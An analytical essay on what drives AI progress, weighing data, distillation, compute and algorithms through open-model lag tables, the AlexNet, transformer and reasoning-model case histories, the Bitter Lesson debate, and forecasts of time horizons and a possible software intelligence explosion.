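Distillation and synthetic data let one model benefit from the compute used on another by training on text the other generated, so it is debatable whether to count the gain as a contribution of data. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models of a given ability. One estimate is that this cost falls by a factor of about 3 each year.

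Reinforcement learning can also be seen as a way of turning compute into data. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* described it this way in June 2026, because the model attempts a task hundreds or thousands of times and learns from the attempts that pass a check. Under this description, the division of credit between data and compute depends partly on how the generated data is counted. The method also requires that the model sometimes succeed at the start, since otherwise it has no good attempts to learn from.

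People supply much of that starting point. Companies such as Surge and Mercor hire lawyers, consultants and other specialists to write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build reinforcement learning environments, where models practise tasks such as using a web browser or preparing financial models in Excel. Epoch AI reports that Surge's revenue had passed a billion dollars by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data. This spending shows that the companies believe the data is valuable, but nobody has published a measurement of how much it improved their models' capabilities.

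Millidge sees this as a return of the expert system. Companies again pay specialists to write down what they know, one field at a time, though as worked examples instead of rules. The work is similar, which suggests that learning from data has not made human expertise unnecessary. The methods are less alike. DEC's staff had to write and maintain the rules that XCON followed, whereas a neural network can combine what it learned from different examples and sometimes handle a case that no expert wrote down. Millidge takes the need for so many examples as a sign that current models still lack an essential part of general learning.

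Patel goes further and doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. A person hears and reads perhaps 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. Larger networks cannot close the gap if the Chinchilla formula is right. In the corrected version, Chinchilla's limited size adds 0.081 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.075. An infinitely large network would remove the first term, so the second could rise to 0.156 without making the total worse. The saving in data is then

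$$\left(\frac{0.156}{0.075}\right)^{1/0.366} \approx 7$$

Patel, using the original constants, gets about 10. Both figures are far smaller than the gap between models and people. But the gap could be large in 2026 even if learning algorithms had improved steadily since 2019, so it is better evidence that today's algorithms are inefficient than that they have not improved.

Ho finds the case for data persuasive but incomplete. Models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than designs whose benefits appear at scale do. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found extremely fast progress.

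### What the speed of catching up reveals

Patel also cites the short lag between open and closed models as evidence for the importance of data. In mid-2026, models whose weights anyone could download were only about four months behind the best closed models. Patel reasons that a rival can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but cannot extract its training settings or small design improvements that way. Patel argues that catching up would take longer if those settings and improvements drove most of the progress.

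How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general benchmarks and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measured the lag in cybersecurity. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) used METR's time horizons, and *How far behind are open models?* compared benchmarks with public questions to benchmarks with private ones.

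| Source | Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks, May 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks, May 2026 | 8–10 months |

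The gap between the last two rows suggests that some of the catching up comes from practice for known tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a developer can build training environments that closely mimic a public benchmark. They found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. This supports the view that targeted data raises scores quickly, and it makes a short lag weaker evidence of equal ability.

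Closed models may also exist for months before the public can use them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. A lag measured from release dates excludes that time.

Even a true lag of three months would not show that distillation was responsible. Cloutier and colleagues describe rivals identifying a leader's main advances, reverse-engineering them and building their own versions, with some additional help from distillation. DeepSeek publishes detailed reports on its designs, so some improvements to algorithms spread at least as easily as data. Data can also be hard to copy. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, argues that the emphasis on distillation overlooks how much Chinese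 laboratories gain from building their own reinforcement-learning environments. In that case data would still be important, but the laboratories would be producing it themselves.

Another problem with Patel's inference is that followers and leaders may improve for different reasons. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory with little compute to become more efficient: improve its own algorithms and data faster than its rivals, copy their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first could take it past the leader. A short lag can therefore show that knowledge spreads quickly, but the leader's own progress must have come from somewhere else, because it had no better model to distil.

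## Case histories of breakthroughs: how hardware, data and ideas depended on one another

Individual breakthroughs show in more detail where a leader's progress comes from. A case history can show that a breakthrough needed some ingredient, because earlier attempts without it failed, but not how much of the gain that ingredient produced. AlexNet, the transformer and reasoning models each combined old ideas with something that had only recently become available.

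| | Old | New | What had to come together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Convolution, back-propagation, rectified linear units | ImageNet, dropout, fast convolution code for graphics chips | A large network, over a million labelled pictures, cheap parallel arithmetic |
| Transformer (2017) | Attention, as an addition to recurrent networks | Attention without recurrence | Parallel chips and plenty of text |
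| Reasoning models (since 2024) | Reinforcement learning | Large-scale training of written-out reasoning | A capable base model, checkable problems, compute for many attempts |

### AlexNet and the transformer

AlexNet had about 60 million parameters. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. They split the network across both cards because one card had too little memory.

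The data, the training method and the hardware depended on one another. ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures were an enormous collection for the time, but a network of this size could still memorise them. Dropout reduced the memorising but roughly doubled the amount of training the network needed. The extra training was practical because the graphics cards were fast. On hardware ten times slower, each run would have taken about two months.

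Large networks needed a great deal of parallel arithmetic, but not necessarily graphics cards. In the same year, a team at Google trained a network with about a billion connections on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. Graphics cards made the arithmetic cheap enough for a university laboratory. The case also doesn't show how to divide the credit among hardware, data and ideas for a result that was three to six years ahead of a very short trend.

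The transformer's design relies on hardware that can do many calculations at once. An LSTM must process tokens one at a time, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in sequence, however many processors are free. A transformer that predicts text compares each token with all the earlier ones. The same passage requires about half a million comparisons, but none depends on the result of another, so a graphics chip can do thousands at once. On a computer with one fast processor, the transformer would have had much less of an advantage over the LSTM.

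Inventing the transformer took little compute, but finding out how valuable it was took more. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates that all the experiments in the transformer paper used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, on a single machine with eight graphics chips. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever recalls that the number of chips was between 8 and 64, and reckons that even 64 would equal about two chips of 2025. Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous immediately and that researchers adopted it as it kept working at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. This fits the retraining experiments, in which the transformer's estimated lead over the LSTM grew from about 90× to 1,300× as training runs grew.

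### Reasoning models

Reinforcement learning was decades old by 2024, and AlphaGo had used it to learn Go. Using it to teach a language model to reason requires a model that is already fairly good, because the method depends on rewarding successful attempts. A model that solves a mathematics problem once in 20 tries will produce about five successes to learn from in 100 attempts. If it succeeds only once in a million tries, there is a 99.99 percent chance that all 100 attempts will fail, leaving nothing to reward. Pre-training on human text supplied the starting ability.

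The method also needs a lot of compute. In its simplest form, as Sutskever describes it, the model may take thousands of steps before it gives an answer, and the grade for that answer becomes the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing from a long attempt until it ends. Training also requires problems whose answers can be graded, and companies pay specialists partly to supply them.

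OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of these models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the advance in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, o1's probable predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much, although the reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave gains between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

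Some of that gain came from having the models generate longer reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", which makes its output 10 to 20 times as long. Ho and Berg compared the two modes and attributed roughly half the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to reasoning training and half to the longer output, or about a factor of three each. So an advance that people usually credit to an algorithm depended partly on extra compute.

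The estimate is rough because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The gain also varies by task. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, and reasoning barely helped models guess where a photograph was taken.

It can even be hard to say which ingredient came first. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on a base model called V3, but it had already trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

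### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that the history of AI has a clear pattern. The argument of Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, goes roughly like this:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so researchers will soon have far more of it than they have now.
2. Researchers like to build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, and this helps in the short term.
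3. In the long run these programs stop improving, and the built-in knowledge makes it harder to use more computation.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, general methods that keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton concludes that researchers should give AI systems ways of discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered. In chess, deep search beat programs based on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed programs that encoded facts about phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes.

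The pattern is real, but the essay simplifies the cases. Sutton places the decisive speech competition in the 1970s, while the contest Koch and Peterson describe, in which a statistical model narrowly beat a rule-based one, took place in 1987. Deep Blue searched on a huge scale, but grandmasters had also helped its developers improve its chess knowledge. In all four fields, a program's success is fairly easy to check, so they may not be typical of other fields.

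Sutton argues in the essay that when computation is growing, researchers should develop search and learning methods. These are themselves algorithms, so the essay does not show that compute matters more than algorithms, though people often cite it for that. The transformer fits his argument well because it was a new algorithm that made better use of more compute. The four premises don't establish how much of the gain to credit to the algorithm and how much to the compute.

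Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once headed MIT's AI laboratory, replied within days with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that successful systems still rely on human ingenuity, but in different places. A convolutional network slides the same filter over the whole picture because its designers know that an object can appear anywhere. Brooks thinks that making a network learn this would make training many times more expensive. People also choose the network's layout and training procedure, and they assemble and label the examples. Brooks would compare methods by everything they require, including human ingenuity and electricity.

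Later evidence supports both Sutton and Brooks. In 2020 researchers at Google trained a transformer to recognise images without convolution. It did worse than good convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet, and better when first trained on about 300 million other images. Sutton would predict this, since the knowledge built into convolution helped at small scale and stopped helping at large scale. But people still designed the transformer, and the spending on expert-written examples looks very much like the relocated human work that Brooks described. A commenter on Brooks's reply sensibly suggests building in only knowledge that excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones, though it is difficult to know in advance which knowledge does that.

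Brooks also doubted Sutton's first premise, citing computer architects who reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. That was too pessimistic for AI chips. Barnett uses an estimate that the computing performance a dollar buys for pre-training rises about 1.3-fold a year, doubling in a little over two and a half years. Training compute has grown much faster than that because companies have spent more, so Sutton's first premise now depends on investors as well as chip makers.

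### The hardware lottery

In an essay that introduced the term "hardware lottery", the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. A good idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for decades. Neural networks are an example, since they need many simple multiplications at once and most computers before the 2000s did only a few operations at a time.

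According to Communications of the ACM, Bell Labs worked on specialised neural-network chips while developing its digit reader. But the chips that eventually made large networks affordable came from the computer games market, which had nothing to do with the merits of neural networks.

The transformer probably beat the LSTM partly because it made fuller use of graphics chips. Hooker's argument implies that this may have been the main reason, but the transformer still did better when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs by number of operations, which ignores how quickly a chip performs them. A supporter of Hooker could answer that the LSTM's slowness discouraged people from improving it. The later success of the xLSTM, which can process a whole passage in parallel during training, somewhat supports that answer.

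*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. The example is imperfect, because many text-diffusion models are transformers and would benefit from the same chips. Such chips would do more to hold back a design whose calculations follow a very different pattern.

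*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware too. It recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to make those chips. DeepSeek did something similar when it stored some of V4's parameters in a format that only future chips may be able to exploit fully. A company that trains large models is in a much better position to influence hardware this way than a graduate student with an unusual idea.

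### The compute that research needs

Compute can also help improve algorithms, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for nine of them used a negligible number of operations. Several of these nine perform the same calculation more efficiently, so their inventors could show that the result was unchanged without training a whole model. Such experiments could still need a lot of hardware. Those for ZeRO, a way of dividing training among many chips, needed a system nearly 600 times as powerful as the transformer team's machine.

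For the other innovations, the compute used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than chips became cheaper. Yet about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with at most eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This seems to contradict Josephson, who thinks researchers need large amounts of compute to find the most valuable algorithms. The transformer shows how both could be partly right. Its original experiments fall well below Barnett's GPT-2 limit, but many later and larger runs established its value. Barnett's method leaves out those runs, along with failed experiments that nobody published. It also gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment. But researchers may have used more compute than they needed, since with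 less available they would probably have designed smaller experiments.

Companies behave as though experiments are worth the expense. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or answering users.

### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released that February, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

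The main reason was the new kind of post-training. Developers had usually spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could achieve the same overall performance with only $20 million of pre-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

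OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and data that take time to prepare. Anthropic was ahead in programming, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something. OpenAI was also short of chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that it had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP, the next hundredfold step, would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months.

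GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, but it did at least as well as the scaling trend predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated how scores rise with pre-training compute from eight Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, all released within eight months. tmychow believes OpenAI was unhappy because a smaller Anthropic model was better at programming. More pre-training still produced a better model, but by 2025 spending the same money elsewhere produced a larger improvement.

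Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training runs, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was making progress with less compute overall. Counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to 9 billion in 2025.

### Whether scaling has given way to research

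*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) says that computer scientists have debated for decades whether bigger is always better. Hooker's later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain, and that small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

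Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in training compute between Llama 3 8B and Falcon 180B. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so the rule $C \approx 6ND$ gives about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for the small model and $4 \times 10^{24}$ for the large one. That is still a large reduction, about fivefold, for a model released some seven months later. The small model beat the older, larger one, but size still helped with the newer methods, as Meta's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was better than the 8-billion one.

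Sutskever drew a similar conclusion in November 2025, when he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an "age of research" and 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", in which nearly every company followed the same recipe. He said that pre-training would run out of data, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. AI was therefore returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". Two days after reporting the interview, The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) added his clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but "something important" would still be missing.

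Sutskever has an interest in this view, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to compete through research with rivals that have much more money. His periods are also less distinct than their names suggest. Training compute doubled about every six months during the "age of research", and both the Chinchilla rule and reasoning models were developed during the "age of scaling".

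Scaling also takes research. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Millidge (2026) warns against treating it as trivial just because larger models with more compute generally get better. An OpenAI engineer quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* said that GPT-4.5 needed more chips than the company had in any one cluster, so the team had to change its software to train across several. xAI trained Grok 4 on an exceptionally large scale, yet it was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers told Transformer that it lacked its rivals' improvements in algorithms.

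Models have kept improving since the interview. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's capability index. Progress did not stall, and Sutskever had already disowned the idea that it would, but the gain doesn't show whether scale or research was responsible. OpenAI has not published GPT-6's training compute. Epoch AI had predicted that it would exceed GPT-4.5's, partly because post-training could not remain a low-compute alternative for long. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1 percent of pre-training compute to an equal amount in eight months.

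In You's forecast, no new pre-training run would reach $10^{27}$ FLOP before 2027. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, guesses that the largest models of 2026 had already reached $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. If so, the pause in pre-training growth was shorter than You expected.

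## What forecasting models take from the record

The size of future training runs is only one of the inputs to a forecast of AI capabilities. Most forecasting models multiply the expected growth in compute by the expected growth in efficiency, then convert the result into some measure of what the models can do. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write a leading developer's effective compute after $t$ years as

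$$E_t = E_0\,(g_i\, g_h\, g_a)^t$$

Here $g_i$ is the yearly growth factor for spending on training, $g_h$ for the operations a dollar buys, and $g_a$ for efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. The product $g_i g_h$ is the growth in training compute, which has been four- to fivefold a year.

To convert effective compute into capability, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The paper compares larger and smaller models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and finds that the horizon grows roughly as the 0.454 power of effective compute, so ten times more effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer.

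Suppose training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year. Ho's 2024 study put efficiency growth at about 3× a year, and his best guess in 2026 was 10×. After five years the two rates give very different results:

| Growth over five years | Efficiency 3× a year | Efficiency 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,800× | 1,800× |
| Efficiency | 243× | 100,000× |
| Effective compute | 450,000× | 185 million× |
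| Time horizon | 370× | 5,700× |

At 3× a year the horizon should double about every 7 months, and at 10× about every 5. A model that starts with a horizon of 12 hours would end up with a horizon of about two working years at the lower rate and 34 working years at the higher. The past record does not clearly favour either rate. METR measured a doubling time of 6.4 months for the period since 2019 and 4.3 months for the period since 2023.

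Forecasters who agree on effective compute can still disagree about how much a difference in it matters. If the slope in METR's formula is 1, the two models in the example would complete an eight-hour task 99.8 and 99.99 percent of the time. Someone who needs only eight-hour tasks done would hardly notice the difference, although one model's time horizon is 15 times the other's. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any score with a ceiling, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially, as long as both benefit from better chips and algorithms. When measured by time horizon, however, the gap between the two developers keeps widening.

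Much of the divergence in the table disappears if the forecaster uses the historical record to estimate how much capability each doubling of effective compute produces. If efficiency grew faster than people thought, each doubling must have produced less capability, and the two corrections cancel. If compute and efficiency both keep growing at their old rates, the forecast then just extends the old capability trend. The split between compute and efficiency matters when the growth rate of one of them is about to change.

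### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen if the growth of compute slowed. In their model, the only input to research on algorithms is the compute spent on experiments, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Efficiency can then grow steadily only if experiments keep getting bigger or more numerous. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, this gives

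$$g_{\text{horizon}} = 0.454\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

where each $g$ is now a growth rate on a logarithmic scale, $\lambda$ is how strongly progress responds to more experiments, and $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Models would reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. METR has since measured faster growth in the length of tasks models can complete. This would bring these dates forward and probably shorten the delays, because more of the progress would come before the slowdown.

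The model assumes a link between efficiency and compute. The record provides no test of this link because compute grew at a fairly steady rate from 2018 to 2025, without a slowdown. The Llama and Qwen comparison supports only the conversion from effective compute to time horizon. Including researchers as a second input makes little difference. If compute growth halves and hiring continues as before, horizon growth falls by about 45 percent instead of 50.

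If efficiency gains came mainly from ideas or data that need no extra compute, a slowdown would do much less damage. Starting from a doubling time of seven months, and fitting the conversion to that record, the possibilities are:

| | Efficiency 3× a year | Efficiency 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth halves, and efficiency growth with it | 14 months | 14 months |
| Compute growth halves, efficiency unaffected | 10 months | 9 months |
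| Compute stops growing, efficiency unaffected | 17 months | 12 months |

Gundlach and colleagues give a different reason to expect growth in compute and efficiency to slow together. Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run, they infer that limits on energy, chips or the legal size of runs could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Such limits could also keep researchers from noticing methods that help mainly in large runs.

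Forethought accepts much of this for pre-training but draws a weaker conclusion about the future. Its estimate that efficiency doubles every 13 months at fixed compute, instead of every 7, should lower a forecast if the future resembles the past. But scale dependence is also a reason to doubt that it will. Each increase in compute may make a new set of methods worthwhile, and the number of good methods found at one scale is a poor guide to how many exist at the next. Forethought therefore thinks the evidence could move a forecast in either direction. It also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning only suggestive, because nobody has measured how the gain changes with scale.

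Patel and Han measured a gain of about 1.57× a year at fixed compute, which is some evidence of progress without larger runs. But the people who developed the newer recipes and corpora had growing amounts of compute for their experiments, so the result does not show that they could have made the same progress without that growth.

### If AI speeds up AI research

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI improves AI research fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, even with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this as two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute yields on those tasks. Too little capability slows progress because people must still do the remaining tasks,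 and too little efficiency slows it because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

Each kind of progress has a return, which is how many times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (For capability, the quantity that doubles is the most research that would be possible with unlimited AI labour.) Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed one. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability, based largely on METR's time horizons. For efficiency it is

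$$r_E = \frac{\text{growth of efficiency}}{\text{growth of research staff}} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

with both rates in logarithmic units, so that 0.92 means about 2.5× a year.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of plausible values for the inputs. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of them, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 percent. Progress accelerated in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

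The efficiency rate is a weighted average of four estimates that measure different things. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running models, which is 3.2× a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, because running costs determine how many AI researchers a company can afford. The 2024 language study and the study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu each get a sixth, as does the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that does not depend on scale, which is only about 1.09× a year. Leaving out this last estimate would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26. If 1.09× were the right rate for a world with fixed compute, the return would be about 0.1 and there would be no explosion. Few of the simulation's draws are that low, since 95 percent lie between about 1.5× and 7.5× a year.

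Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that experiments need, while Whitfill and colleagues make that compute the only input to research and so rule out an explosion by assumption. Tadepalli cites a calculation in which counting experiments as a research input would raise the growth of inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 and lower the efficiency return to 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues raise a problem with the way such models define efficiency. The usual model is $C = A \cdot T$, where $C$ is capability, $T$ is training compute and $A$ is efficiency, calculated as a residual. This is misspecified if progress favours large runs. They offer an extreme alternative:

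$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

Suppose $T$ stays at 100 while AI researchers raise $A$ from 10 to 1,000. In the usual model, capability rises a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000. In the alternative model, it stops at 10,000 because the better algorithms need larger runs than the fixed compute allows. A forecaster with data only from years when $T$ was ahead of $A$ could not tell the two models apart. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out an explosion, since researchers with fixed compute might look for methods that suit small runs.

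Their own rough calculation suggests that progress was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026. With efficiency growing 3× a year, self-sustaining progress would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research 15 percent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from AI, which is probably too high, while the company's models improved by 16 points, or 9 percent a point. But the threshold depends on the disputed rate of efficiency progress. At Ho's 10× a year, with the other values unchanged, it would fall to about 7 percent, and the engineers' reports would imply that acceleration had begun.

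Data might be a further obstacle. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop progress from accelerating. Once AI surpasses the experts whom companies now pay to write examples, it will have to produce better examples itself. It will also have less material from which to learn about new techniques than current models had for transformers, which were covered in millions of tutorials and programs. Forethought expects such problems to make an explosion take at most about twice as long.

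The argument assumes that the handicap is about the same at every stage. If successive advances would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, each would still be shorter than the one before if all took 50 percent longer. But if the factor multiplying these times grew by a third at each step, all three would take the same time and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought is less confident about compute. If holding training compute fixed halved the speed of algorithmic progress, it would also halve the return to software research, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Halving Tadepalli's 1.07 would put it well below one.

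### The chance of another change of method

These models mostly treat efficiency as a quantity that grows smoothly, but much of the past growth may have come from a few inventions. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, efficiency improved about 2.1× a year between 2012 and 2023, but would have improved only about 1.2× without the move from the LSTM to the transformer. Forecasters who extend the old trend therefore assume, usually without saying so, that something as useful as the transformer will be invented about once a decade. If they also add a bonus for a possible new method, they count it twice.

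AI researchers have changed their methods several times, so it seems reasonable to expect another change, but it is hard to say how soon. Suppose such changes arrive at random, at a constant average rate. If only the turns to statistics and deep learning count, there were two between 1956 and 2026, which implies a 25 percent chance of another within ten years. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval runs from 3 to 64 percent. If AlexNet, the transformer and reasoning models count as separate changes, there were three in the 16 years after 2010, which implies an 85 percent chance, with an interval from 32 to over 99 percent.

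People decide with hindsight which advances to count, and that choice matters at least as much as the small sample. The transformer counts as a turning point because it kept working as training runs grew. The rate of turning points is also unlikely to have stayed constant while the number of researchers and their compute increased so much. More researchers could find the next method sooner, or they could be so committed to transformers that they overlook it.

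A new method might not cause a jump in performance, since most of the transformer's lead over the LSTM appeared only as training runs grew. Someone may already have published the transformer's successor without enough compute to show how good it is.
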